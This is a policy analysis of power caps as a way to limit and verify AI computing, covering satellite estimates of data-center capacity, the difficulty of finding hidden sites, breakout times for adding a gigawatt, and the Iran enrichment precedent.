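In practice, dividing training among sites is less efficient because the sites have to exchange updates. For a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each, a full exchange is 8 trillion bits, which takes eight seconds over a link that carries a trillion bits per second. Many training cycles take about that long. Developers can pay for faster links, or they can exchange updates less often, which may make each operation less useful. Reinforcement learning is easier to divide because the sites that generate attempts don't need to wait for one another at every step.

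When one tightly synchronized job runs on several campuses, the power draw at each campus rises and falls on the same schedule, according to *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026). A regulator with power readings taken at short intervals from all the sites could look for matching patterns as evidence of such a job. Sites that synchronize less often would be harder to match.

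A cap on the total power available to a developer would close the gap, but calculating that total requires rental contracts as well as electricity contracts, since developers rent so much of their capacity. Countries would also have to cooperate, because a company could otherwise split a training run between two of them and stay within each one's limit.

### Limiting both on purpose

Supporters of a power cap can reply that they want to limit inference too. AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, as Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes. The company estimated that AI-driven work accounted for about 12% of its R&D computing in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Kaplan writes that developers must avoid letting AI improve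 itself without human oversight. A rule that restricted only training runs would still let AI systems do AI research, because they do it through inference.

The harm from a model that can carry out cyberattacks or replace workers also depends partly on how many copies run inference at once, and a power cap directly limits that number. For people worried about these harms, limiting inference along with training is an advantage, and they don't need meters that can tell the two apart.

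A cap on all AI power mostly burdens companies and users outside frontier development. Epoch AI's median estimates for the five leading developers add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about 30% of all the AI computing capacity sold by then. The rest serves other businesses, including search, advertising and cloud customers.

A power cap would also hurt users of the leading models. OpenAI's inference capacity in 2025 was about one watt per user, and a company at its limit could add users only by giving each one less or by using more efficient chips and models. In spring 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic's customers faced usage limits and outages because the company lacked server capacity. Yet in the first half of that year, less than a third of Anthropic's computing bill went to serving customers. This suggests that a company short of power will ration its users before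 it gives up research.

A government could try to stop companies from diverting power to training by requiring them to reserve some of it for serving the public. To enforce the requirement, it would have to know which chips were serving users and which were training models, and it could not learn that from the megawatt limit.

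## How hard power capacity is to hide

Data centers need large outdoor equipment, such as substations, generators and cooling units, that satellites can photograph. If a site's location is known, the photographs usually allow a reasonable estimate of its power capacity. Finding an undeclared site is much harder, and satellite images may not help at all if the site is below about 10 MW.

### Measuring a known site

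Epoch AI estimates a site's power in roughly this order:

1. Locate the site from company statements, news reports or permits. If these name only a county, analysts search satellite images of the area. They found Amazon's data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, by comparing buildings on freshly cleared land with an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.
2. Confirm that it is a data center. A warehouse can have the same shape and size, but it doesn't have cooling units around the walls or on the roof, a row of backup generators and a substation.
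3. Identify the type of cooling, count the units and measure their fans.
4. Estimate how much heat each unit can remove. Epoch AI uses a model based on the specifications of several hundred cooling products.
5. Convert the cooling capacity into power.
6. Compare the result with permits, company statements and any information about the chips.

The fifth step uses this formula:

*IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead*

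The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lights, which makes the cooling load somewhat larger than the IT power. Multiplying the IT power by the peak PUE then gives the facility power.

At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Its model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which is 211.7 MW by the standard industry conversion (4,396 watts for every three gallons per minute). The permit figure confirms the cooling capacity but not the IT power, which could be from 175 to 210 MW if the peak PUE is 1.2.

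The same tower model gave 1.5 GW for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin. Epoch AI's analysts caught the error because the figure was unrealistic for a building of that size, and they later learned that the units they had taken for cooling towers were air-cooled condensers. A smaller error of the same kind might have gone unnoticed. Epoch AI has also tuned the model to fit its reference data, so its estimates may be somewhat less accurate for unfamiliar sites.

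About 80% of Epoch AI's estimates have an error within a factor of 1.4, which is accurate enough to rank sites but imprecise for enforcing a limit. Suppose a law caps each site at 500 MW of IT power. If overestimates and underestimates are equally common, an inspector would need an estimate of 700 MW to be about 90% sure that a site was over the limit. A national total is easier to estimate because independent errors partly cancel. If the errors were independent, the total for ten sites of equal size would be within about 11% of the true value 80% of the time. The real error is probably larger because one model produces all ten estimates, so its mistakes would repeat across sites.

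Commercial satellite images are cheap, at roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Most features of a data center are recognizable at a resolution of 50 centimeters, but the small fans on air-cooled chillers are recognizable only at resolutions finer than 30 centimeters. Water-cooled chillers are usually indoors, where satellites can't see them, and in hot, dry countries such as the United Arab Emirates, substations often are too.

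Analysts can also use images to correct what companies say. The Federation of American Scientists compared images of a data center in Ajman, in the Emirates, and of xAI's Colossus in Memphis with public announcements, and found inconsistencies at both sites. Its analysis covers only sites of at least 50–100 MW, because smaller ones may occupy existing or urban buildings with no clear signature.

Computing capacity is harder to see than power capacity. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects that the whole site's IT power will grow from 237 to 395 MW by late 2028, while its computing capacity grows from 199,000 to 904,000 H100-equivalents. A satellite could confirm the 67% increase in power, but not most of the 4.5-fold increase in computing, which would come from new chips inside the buildings.

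### Finding an undeclared site

Epoch AI's database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity. The rest may be missing only because the analysts concentrate on large sites, mostly in the United States, and generally leave out those that opened before 2024. The 46% is what a small team could find from public sources when few owners were trying to hide, so it doesn't indicate how much a determined government could conceal.

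*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), written for the Existential Risk Observatory, a research and advocacy group, examines how detection changes as a site shrinks. It counts roughly 1,000 H100-equivalents per megawatt.

| Size (H100-equivalents) | Power | Cooling outside the building | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | Much larger buildings |
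| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 100 kW | Packaged air-conditioning units | 43% of American commercial buildings |

A 10 MW site stands out because its cooling is unusually large for its building. The site fits into about 2,000 square meters, and only 3% of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A 1 MW site uses the same kind of chillers as a mid-size office. A 100 kW site fits in a 12-meter shipping container.

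Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detection mostly works down to about 10 MW if nobody is trying to hide the site, and gets much worse below that. The limit is in megawatts, so more computing fits under it as chips improve. At the current improvement rate of 40% a year, a 10 MW site could hold twice as many H100-equivalents in two years.

#### One classifier and four misses

The evidence for the 10 MW limit comes mainly from one program, Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), which looks for data centers in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. The four had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW, and one of the 0.5 MW sites was probably a university cluster.

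Four misses are too few to show where detection starts to fail. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the limit could be anywhere in that range. Even a program that found half of all small sites would miss four in a row one time in sixteen.

Koopmanschap and Barten don't report how many larger sites were in the sample or how often the program raised false alarms. The false-alarm rate is essential for a search because somebody would have to check every building the program flagged. If it wrongly flagged one ordinary building in a hundred, scanning a million would produce 10,000 false alarms. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the limit rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

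#### Deliberate concealment

The 10 MW limit also assumes that the owner isn't hiding anything. Koopmanschap and Barten say that with active concealment, nobody can fully rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. They describe the effect of concealment as very uncertain, so this range is largely a judgment. Under the assumptions used earlier for training runs, a site in that range could complete a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run in 17 days to five and a half months.

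*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers whether a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, drawing 150–200 MW, could be hidden on the seabed. Satellites would probably not detect its heat except in shallow, calm water. Power and cooling would be manageable, but the cluster would break down too often to keep repaired. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, the run was interrupted about every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would stop about every half hour, and many of the repairs have to be done by hand.

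Building an underwater cluster would also attract attention. Only 14–17 countries can build full-size submarines, which takes the same skill as building large pressure vessels. Of the world's roughly 60 cable-laying ships, perhaps 20–30 can lay the necessary power cable, and commercial ships carry transponders. Teague and colleagues therefore think a state would more likely put a secret site underground or disguise it as an ordinary industrial building. A large site on land takes a year or more to build, though, and satellites can photograph it repeatedly before the roof goes on.

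### Searching the electricity records

A data center disguised as another kind of building still needs power. A utility could search its records for a large load that hardly changes between day and night, since most commercial buildings use far less power at night. But data centers would be difficult to pick out this way because many other customers have the same pattern.

Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably too low because it misses many company-owned and Chinese sites. Smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospital campuses can also draw 10 MW day and night. Above 100 kW, there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centers, plus millions of mid-size commercial customers in the United States alone. Many of those customers run refrigeration or telephone equipment all night.

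Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that power use would help detect AI computing spread across many sites. A cluster of 5,000 H100s draws about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. A government could link twenty such clusters into one with 100,000 H100s. They argue that if this made training 30% more expensive, a state that wanted to break an agreement could easily afford it.

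An operator can also stay out of the utility's records by generating its own power, but gas turbines are large and have exhaust stacks that show up in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten worry that policies encouraging data centers to generate their own power will make such plants look normal. They still recommend using satellite images and utility records together, since a building that looks ordinary from above may have an unusual electricity bill.

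#### Random inspections

*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) considers a case where all data centers and cryptocurrency mines have been declared, and a covert operator hides "islands" of 16 to 2,048 chips within the load of other businesses. It treats any site with an average load more than five times the island's as a possible host. The goal is to find at least one island within two years, before the operator finishes a training run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP.

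At 35% utilization, that run would need about 23,000 H100s for the full two years. This means 12 islands of 2,048 chips or about 1,430 islands of 16, and in practice more, because slow links between sites waste computing. Smaller islands are harder to recognize, but there are more of them to find. If inspectors choose sites at random and always recognize an island when they visit one, the number of visits needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one is approximately

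*inspections = possible hosts × (1 − 0.05<sup>1/islands</sup>)*

Inspectors have to visit about 22% of the possible hosts when the chips are in 12 large islands, but only 0.2% when they are scattered across 1,430 small ones. If there were 1,000 possible hosts for the large islands and a million for the small ones, the inspectors would need about 220 visits in the first case and 2,100 in the second. Scattering the chips would thus require about ten times as many visits, although there would be a thousand times as many possible hosts.

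For comparison, the study plots the number of workplace inspections made each year by OSHA, the American safety regulator. But OSHA inspects businesses in its own country. A government running a secret program would choose places where foreign inspectors can't go, such as military bases, so random visits to ordinary businesses would find nothing.

The two-year window is a target for how quickly inspectors should find a site, not a forecast of how long it would stay hidden. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* derives the window, about 740 days, from how quickly finished covert computing loses its value. Detection within that time would be far too slow to stop smaller runs, which even a 10 MW site could finish within months.

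### Chips with no known owner

Another way to judge how much could be hidden is to count the chips that haven't been traced to a specific company. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data on the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold through 2025, which they simply call chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million are in the category for China and 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

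Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace most of the remaining chips, leaving about a million H100-equivalents unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. At the average efficiency of chips sold through 2025, a cluster that size would need a little over 1 GW of IT power. The true maximum is probably much lower, because a cluster could reach the bound only if all the untraced chips belonged to the same secret project. But the bound excludes chips with known owners, and a company or government can move some of those to an undeclared building.

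Smuggled chips are more direct evidence because people tried to hide them. Epoch AI estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers had diverted between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, about 3% of the world's stock, and running that many would take roughly 700 MW of IT power. So buyers can obtain enough chips for several large data centers despite American export controls.

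This shows that tracking chips is also difficult, but not that 700 MW of data centers can be kept secret. The export controls restrict the sale of the chips, so a Chinese company that runs them has little reason to hide the building from its own government or utility. The chips may also be in data centers that analysts already know about.

### What happened when mining became illegal

Cryptocurrency miners also fill buildings with computers that run day and night, and some governments have tried to shut them down. Where mining is legal, miners don't need to keep their sites small. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the U.S. Energy Information Administration identified 137 American mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW per site. The largest reach 500 MW.

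China cracked down on Bitcoin mining in mid-2021. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which estimates miners' locations from their internet addresses, recorded no mining in China that July and August. Its estimate of China's share of world mining was back above a fifth in September and still about a fifth in January 2022. The Cambridge researchers thought that many miners had kept working while making their internet traffic appear to come from abroad, and that small, scattered sites and off-grid power had helped them avoid the authorities.

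Malaysia's energy ministry counted nearly 14,000 premises where cryptocurrency miners had stolen electricity between 2020 and August 2025, and put the national utility's losses at about 4.6 billion ringgit. At an assumed price of half a ringgit per kilowatt-hour, the stolen electricity would average about 185 MW over the period, or 13 kW per premises. Most premises presumably operated for only part of that time, so a typical one would have drawn more while running. Even at several times 13 kW, its power draw would have been tiny compared with the average American mine's.

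The two cases suggest that a ban drives computing into small sites and that a government can find thousands of these sites without ending the practice. AI training would be harder to spread across small sites, because its chips have to exchange far more data than mining machines do and cost much more to replace after a raid.

In other ways, AI would be easier to hide. Someone who steals electricity leaves a gap between the power a utility delivers and the power it bills, and the utility loses money until it finds the cause. A covert AI operator that paid its bills would leave no such gap. The governments of both countries also wanted to find the miners, whereas under an international agreement the government might be the one hiding the chips.

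### Which searches need the other state's help

| Method | What it needs from the state | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Nothing | Small sites look like other buildings |
| Drones and aircraft | Access to its airspace | See only the outside |
| Electricity records | Cooperation from its utilities | Many similar loads, and no record of off-grid power |
| Vibration and noise sensors | Access to the area near the site | Can confirm a suspicion but not search a country |
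| Inspections | Permission to enter | The state can refuse |
| Suppliers' records and informants | Depends on where they are | Fewer traces at small sites |

Satellites are the only method that works reliably against a government that refuses to help, but the smallest site they can detect is larger than for any other method. Most of the methods that might find a 1 MW site require access that such a government could deny. Vibration sensors are useful for underground sites, which satellite cameras cannot see, but someone must first suspect a location and get close to it.

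People may be a better source of evidence than equipment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that a very decentralized network would probably involve many accomplices, any of whom could talk. Data centers also need many specialized components besides chips, so suppliers' records could reveal a purchase that matches no declared site. The paper also recommends checking declared data centers for hidden rooms. If inspectors metered every supply, a cap on a site's total power would make these checks less urgent, because chips in a hidden room would still count toward the cap.

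Experts disagree about how likely it is that AI computing could be kept hidden. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has proposed an international agreement to restrict AI development. Its analysis *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that a combination of methods makes it "highly unlikely" that anyone could keep a scattered training operation secret. Scher reviewed that analysis, but he and Thiergart had judged in an earlier report that a state could probably hide each cluster of 5,000 chips "if they have the chips to begin with".

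That condition explains much of the difference. MIRI assumes an agreement that controls computing hardware, under which a covert project would first have to obtain its chips illegally. Scher and Thiergart likewise prefer tracking chips to searching for data centers, because fewer than 20 factories make the advanced chips that AI needs, but they also recommend monitoring data-center construction.

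Under a power cap without chip tracking, inspectors would have to keep searching for hidden sites for as long as the cap was in force, because new chips could go to undeclared buildings at any time. If inspectors track every new chip from the factory, Koopmanschap and Barten point out, they only need to search when the agreement begins, because no new chips can reach an undeclared building later.

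## How fast undeclared capacity could be added

Finding an undeclared site is most useful before it starts running, so the value of a power cap depends partly on how long a violator needs to build one. Breakout time is the time from a party's decision to exceed the cap until a stated number of extra megawatts is running AI chips. The term comes from nuclear arms control, where it means the time a country needs to produce enough enriched uranium for a weapon. Breakout time for 1 GW of AI power ranges from a few months to about seven years, depending mainly on where the party gets the electricity.

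### Breakout, detection and response

Two other intervals determine whether a given breakout time is long enough. Detection time runs from the decision until the other parties are confident that a violation is under way. Response time runs from then until they have done something effective about it, such as cutting off the supply of chips. They can stop the violation before it succeeds only if

*detection time + response time < breakout time*

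If governments need six months to agree on sanctions, a party that can break out in five months will succeed even if inspectors notice on the first day. If breakout takes three years, inspectors could take two years to notice and still leave governments time to act.

How early analysts can detect a data center depends on what they accept as evidence. At Colossus 2, land clearing began on February 28, 2025, and Epoch AI dates the first running cluster to October 19. An analyst who recognized the project from the clearing would have had almost eight months' warning. By September 8, satellite images showed 121 chillers and several gas turbines, which are much better evidence of a data center, but the first cluster was then only six weeks from running.

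Published build times leave out part of the breakout time. Epoch AI's build times for gigawatt sites, which range from 1 to 3.6 years, start when land clearing or construction becomes visible or appears in local permits. They therefore omit much of the time a company spends choosing land, ordering equipment and arranging power. The range is a better guide to the longest warning that satellites could give than to the full breakout time.

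### How long each stage takes

A violator has to obtain a site, a power source, a building, cooling and chips, and then install and start everything. Most of these stages can overlap, so the total time depends largely on the slowest one.

Power is usually the slowest part of a data center to secure. According to IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), companies can deliver a data center in one to two years, but grid connections can take five to ten years in many places. Electrical Contractor's *How long does it take to power a data center* gives an average wait of seven years for a 100 MW connection in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-center market. In Texas, requests from large customers grew from 63 GW in December 2024 to about 410 GW in April 2026, almost five times the state's record demand of 85 GW. Many of these projects will never be built, but the grid operator still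 has to study the requests.

A large connection also needs transformers. The IEA puts the average wait at two to three years, and analysts at the consulting firm PwC say up to four years for high-capacity units, according to pv magazine USA (2026). A mid-2025 survey cited by Power Magazine found average waits of 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for the type that connects a power plant to the grid.

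Gas turbines let a site avoid the grid, but they also have long delivery times. An executive at Mitsubishi Power said delivery takes five years, according to S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026). GE Vernova's backlog reached 116 GW in July 2026 (Turbomachinery Magazine, 2026), about five years of production at its planned 20–24 GW a year. The wait may be shorter at Siemens Energy, which told S&P Global in June that it had sold out until fiscal 2028 and was quickly filling its slots for 2029 and 2030.

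Buildings at Huawei's Horinger site took an average of about two years to go from the start of shell construction to nearly full operation, according to Epoch AI. A similar building at Huawei's Wuhu campus took an estimated 550 days. Horinger's first building was running 20 months after land clearing began. The whole site took 34 months to reach 170 MW of IT power, while Colossus 2 passed that level in less than eight months.

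| Colossus 2 | Months since land clearing | IT power |
|---|---|---|
| February 28, 2025 | 0 | 0 MW |
| October 19, 2025 | 8 | 239 MW |
| April 6, 2026 | 13 | 490 MW |
| June 15, 2026 | 15.5 | 946 MW |

xAI started with a building already on the site, which saved time. Even so, the project was slower than expected. Quartz (2026) reported a projection of 12 months to a gigawatt, but with a peak PUE of 1.4 the site would have had only about 690 MW of facility power after 13 months.

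Cooling seems to be a smaller obstacle. The 121 chillers in the September image, enough for about 200 MW, were installed within little more than six months of the land clearing. For the next expansion, Epoch AI projects about 1,390 MW of fixed cooling and assumes that mobile coolers could cover the rest of the 1.5 GW.

Chips may take longer to get. The IEA expects a shortage of the high-bandwidth memory used in AI chips to last until at least late 2027. It cites estimates that memory production can support at most about 25 GW of new AI servers a year until then. Once the chips arrive, installation takes a few months. Epoch AI allows three months to fit out a finished building at Horinger, and by default assumes 150 days between a finished roof and first operation.

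### Five ways to get the power

#### A new grid connection

The planned Stargate site in Saline Township, Michigan, will get all its electricity from the local utility, DTE Energy. Foundation work was under way in April 2026, and Epoch AI expects the site to reach its full 1.4 GW in the last quarter of 2028, about two and a half years later. That is much faster than the average in Northern Virginia, but it doesn't count the time DTE and the developer took to reach an agreement.

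The grid-connection queue is an administrative rule, so a government that wanted to exceed a cap could put its own site first. It could also override local opposition. But it would still need transformers, which take two to four years to get unless it takes them from other projects.

#### On-site gas generation

Colossus 2 is the fastest documented case, with 239 MW of IT power in under eight months. According to Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?* (2025), xAI has rented gas generation before connecting to the grid, installed turbines before receiving permits, and taken apart a gas plant overseas and imported it.

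At least three of the seven American Stargate sites also planned on-site gas to avoid grid queues. Abilene combines it with grid power, while Shackelford County in Texas and Doña Ana County in New Mexico will use gas microgrids, small networks that can run separately from the main grid. Epoch AI expects Shackelford County to reach 2 GW and Doña Ana County to reach 2.2 GW in late 2028, so on-site gas doesn't guarantee that a site will add capacity as fast as Colossus 2.

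Gas turbines are unavailable 5–15% of the time because of faults and maintenance. The IEA calculates that a 1 GW data center needs 1.3–1.7 GW of turbines to be as reliable as one on the grid. Because turbine deliveries are so slow, it doubts that on-site generation is always faster than waiting for a grid connection. The IEA used satellites to track 50 GW of planned on-site plants, and 75% of that capacity was still at the pre-construction stage in February 2026. About 5% was complete, the same share as a year earlier.

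A violator could accept lower reliability. If it installed exactly 1 GW of turbines and each was available 90% of the time, it would average about 900 MW. Large training runs already recover from chip failures, so they can tolerate some interruptions. The site would still need batteries, because a turbine can't follow an AI load's rapid swings. In one case cited by the IEA, the power draw of part of a training site rose from 6 to 30 MW in a quarter of a second, whereas a typical small turbine takes about five minutes to reach full output from a standstill.

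#### Unused contracted capacity at declared sites

A site that already has power, cooling and finished halls needs only servers to add computing capacity. Stargate Abilene added 412 MW of IT power in about three months, between late July and November 1, 2026. The last step added about 100,000 Nvidia B300 chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026). Oracle did this openly, but a party could do the same with capacity it had promised to leave empty.

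Outsiders might not notice undeclared capacity for some time. In April 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate of Abilene's running capacity from 0.6 to 0.3 GW after a post by Oracle implied a lower figure. If analysts can be wrong by a factor of two about one of the world's most closely watched sites, they could also miss a few hundred extra megawatts there.

The amount of spare capacity is harder to estimate. The Electric Power Research Institute, an American research organization cited by the IEA, found that large cloud companies' sites used an average of 75% of their grid-connected capacity over a year, and smaller colocation sites used 57%. Only part of the rest is available for more servers, because sites use more than the average at peak times. New sites have more room, because they often start with oversized connections and fill up gradually.

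#### Converted cryptocurrency mines

Galaxy Digital bought Helios, a 180 MW Bitcoin mine in West Texas, in 2022. Galaxy announced an agreement with an unnamed customer in November 2024, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Galaxy Digital pivots from crypto to AI, signs 200MW deal with CoreWeave*. Conversion work began in May 2025. By July 2026, Galaxy had delivered 133 MW of IT power to the cloud company CoreWeave, according to The Block's *Galaxy delivers 133 MW of critical IT load to CoreWeave* (2026).

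A site can have power before its chips are running. A satellite image from June still showed construction work, and Epoch AI's *Coreweave Helios* (2026) estimated that the chips would not be running at full capacity until the end of August, 15 months after work began and 21 months after the first agreement.

Galaxy avoided the longest wait because the mine already had a grid connection, but it still had to remove the mining hardware and add chillers and backup generators. The later phases at Helios are new buildings, and Epoch AI doesn't expect the last of them to be running at full capacity until the end of 2028.

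#### Diversion from other computing

There is no well-documented example of a large site switching from ordinary computing to AI. The nearest comparison is a change of user at Colossus 2, which Anthropic began using in June 2026. The chips and power supply stayed in place, so this shows only that new users can take over AI chips without construction.

GPUs that already do other work could probably switch to AI within weeks, but few countries are likely to have enough of them to draw a gigawatt. The 15 months of work at Helios are a reasonable guide to how long a full conversion of halls of ordinary servers would take, though a company that kept the existing racks and cooling could finish sooner.

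### An extra gigawatt for a party capped at 5 GW

Suppose a treaty lets a party use up to 5 GW of IT power, and the party wants 1 GW more. The treaty counts only power in use, so the party may own empty data halls. The extra gigawatt would power about 460,000 chips like those in the first cluster at Colossus 2.

If the party has no spare chips, it needs about 4% of the AI servers that the world's memory supply can support in a year. It may not need to place an unusual order, because a party that replaces a fifth of its equipment each year already buys 1 GW of new servers and could store the old servers instead of scrapping them. After a year, it would have enough chips for the violation. The example therefore allows 12 months to collect the chips and another three to install the last of them.

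| Route to 1 GW | Chips in hand | No spare chips |
|---|---|---|
| New grid connection through the normal queue | 7 years | 7 years |
| New gas turbines through the normal queue | 5 years | 5 years |
| Converted cryptocurrency mines | 21 months | 21 months |
| Gas turbines obtained outside the queue | 16 months | 16 months |
| Ordinary data-center halls refitted for AI | 15 months | 15 months |
| Finished halls with unused power | 3–5 months | 15 months |

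The times for installing turbines outside the queue and converting cryptocurrency mines come from Colossus 2 and Helios, and both are somewhat optimistic for a secret project. The 16 months are counted from land clearing rather than from the decision to build, and the party would need seven or eight conversions the size of Helios at the same time. These would take about 1.5 GW of facility power, roughly 15% of the capacity of all known American mines.

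Already having chips doesn't shorten the slowest route, because the party can collect them while it waits for power. On the fastest route, it cuts the breakout time from 15 months to between three and five months. A treaty that also controlled chips could make the times in the second column much longer. Even all the chips that smugglers had diverted by the end of 2025 would probably use less than a gigawatt.

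Suppose inspectors read the meters at declared sites every month, and the other parties need six months to respond. Detection and response could then take up to seven months, too long to stop a party that fills finished halls with chips it already has. A party with finished halls but no chips would need 15 months, but the meters would show nothing until it began to switch the chips on. If it installed all of them in the last three months, the response would again come too late.

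At a new site with its own turbines, the warning would have to come from satellite images. Suppose analysts recognized the site only when chillers appeared, which happened at Colossus 2 after about six months. A response that took another six months would then take effect after about a year. By that time, the first 239 MW would have been running for four months, and the full gigawatt would be about four months away. With Colossus 2's chips, 239 MW could complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about six days.

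The party would gain only modestly compared with what it could gain legally. An extra gigawatt would raise its power by 20%. Replacing a fifth of its chips each year with more efficient ones could give it 27% more computing in two years without exceeding the cap. It would have little reason to break the treaty by a route that takes five or seven years, so the fast routes matter most.

### Is power really the constraint?

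Supporters of a power cap can point to the AI industry's own complaints about getting electricity. If companies that want to build openly have to wait years for it, a violator should have to wait too. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* calls electricity supply the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) argues more narrowly that the United States has enough electricity but can't get it to the data centers.

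Epoch AI's newsletter of December 2025 disagrees. It argues that American power supply stayed flat for decades because demand did, and that real electricity prices barely changed over the last twenty years. The country therefore has many untried ways to add power. Epoch AI considers an aggressive case in which AI needs 100 GW in the United States by 2030, and proposes three main sources:

- Gas. GE Vernova and Siemens Energy alone plan to make more than 200 GW of turbines by 2030, though for customers worldwide. AI companies could also buy turbines that others have ordered.
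- Solar power with batteries and some gas backup. An off-grid site might take about two years to build, but 2 GW of solar panels would cover an area the size of Manhattan.
- Spare capacity on the existing grid. Utilities build for the hottest days, so most of the time they have power left over. One study found room for about 76 GW of new data centers if they cut their annual consumption by 0.25%, at the hours of highest demand.

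Epoch AI argues mainly that a company that can afford the chips for a leading data center can also afford to pay far more for electricity, because the chips cost roughly ten times as much as the power. It concludes that power shortages will add "months — but not years" to construction.

The IEA estimates that on-site gas power with less reliable turbines costs about $180–220 per megawatt-hour, compared with as little as $60 from the grid in the cheapest states. For a 1 GW data center with an average load of 70%, the difference is $0.7–1.0 billion a year. Although that is a large added cost for electricity, it is small compared with the $38 billion that Epoch AI estimates for building a gigawatt of AI capacity.

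Spending more doesn't immediately add turbines, though. Epoch AI gave 18–24 months from order to operation for small simple-cycle turbines and 36–48 months for large combined-cycle ones, which also use the exhaust heat. The five-year waits reported in 2026 are longer than either. Drawing on spare grid capacity is largely untested at this scale, and Epoch AI acknowledges that the study behind the 76 GW figure may be too optimistic.

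The two sides partly answer different questions. A power shortage can hold back an industry that wants tens of gigawatts but hardly delay one determined buyer that wants a single gigawatt. The IEA expects on-site gas to cover only 6–13% of the growth in American data-center capacity to 2030, but worldwide, on-site gas would still support 9–20 GW of data centers. A violator that needs 1 GW could outbid another buyer for that supply. The relevant evidence for a power cap is therefore the fastest project, which reached 946 MW in 15.5 months, rather than the average wait.

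The speed also depends on the country. Epoch AI accepts that China can build power plants faster than the United States but thinks China's shortage of good chips matters more. Grid queues would therefore do little to slow a violation in China, and the breakout time would depend mostly on how quickly the government could collect chips.

### What a cap has to cover

A cap that counted only grid contracts would cover the slowest way to add capacity and miss the faster ones. It would also miss many of the biggest projects. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data centers* (2026) reports that the companies that proposed the largest sites in the first half of 2026 still planned to generate all of those sites' power off the grid.

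Finished but empty halls are the most urgent gap. If the law counts the rated IT power of every hall, with or without chips, the party in the example can't legally keep a gigawatt of empty halls ready. Its fastest large-scale route would then take about 15 months instead of three to five. Closing this gap also requires limits on spare cooling and power equipment at declared sites, which an operator could otherwise describe as reserves.

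Rules on on-site generation must specify when a violation begins. If it begins only when the chips start running, the other parties cannot act on turbines and chillers they can already see in satellite images. Making it a violation to install unapproved generation at a data center could let them respond months earlier. The rule also has to cover rented and mobile turbines, and plants across a border, such as the one in Mississippi that supplies Colossus 2.

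Mines, ordinary data centers, and factories with large grid connections should either count toward the cap or need approval before they switch to AI. At the Stargate site in Lordstown, Ohio, a Foxconn plant already has a connected substation, and the planned data center will probably draw its power from there. A party that wanted to avoid the grid queue could look for closed factories as well as old mines.

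Old chips are the remaining gap. Unless the agreement requires a party to destroy, export or register the chips it replaces, routine upgrades will leave it with a stockpile, and it could exceed the cap as soon as it had the power to run them.

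## Limits on uranium enrichment as a precedent

The negotiators who limited Iran's nuclear program also had to deal with stored machines, empty halls, better equipment and hidden sites. In the 2015 Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union to restrict its capacity to enrich uranium. The agreement lengthened Iran's estimated breakout time from two or three months to about a year. An even closer precedent for a power cap dates from the 1950s, when American intelligence analysts used a Soviet plant's electricity supply to estimate how much bomb material it could make.

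### How enrichment works

Natural uranium is a mix of isotopes, atoms of the same element with different weights. Only about 0.7% of it is uranium-235, which can sustain a chain reaction, and almost all the rest is the heavier uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Power reactors typically use uranium with less than 5% uranium-235, and nuclear weapons use uranium with about 90%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026).

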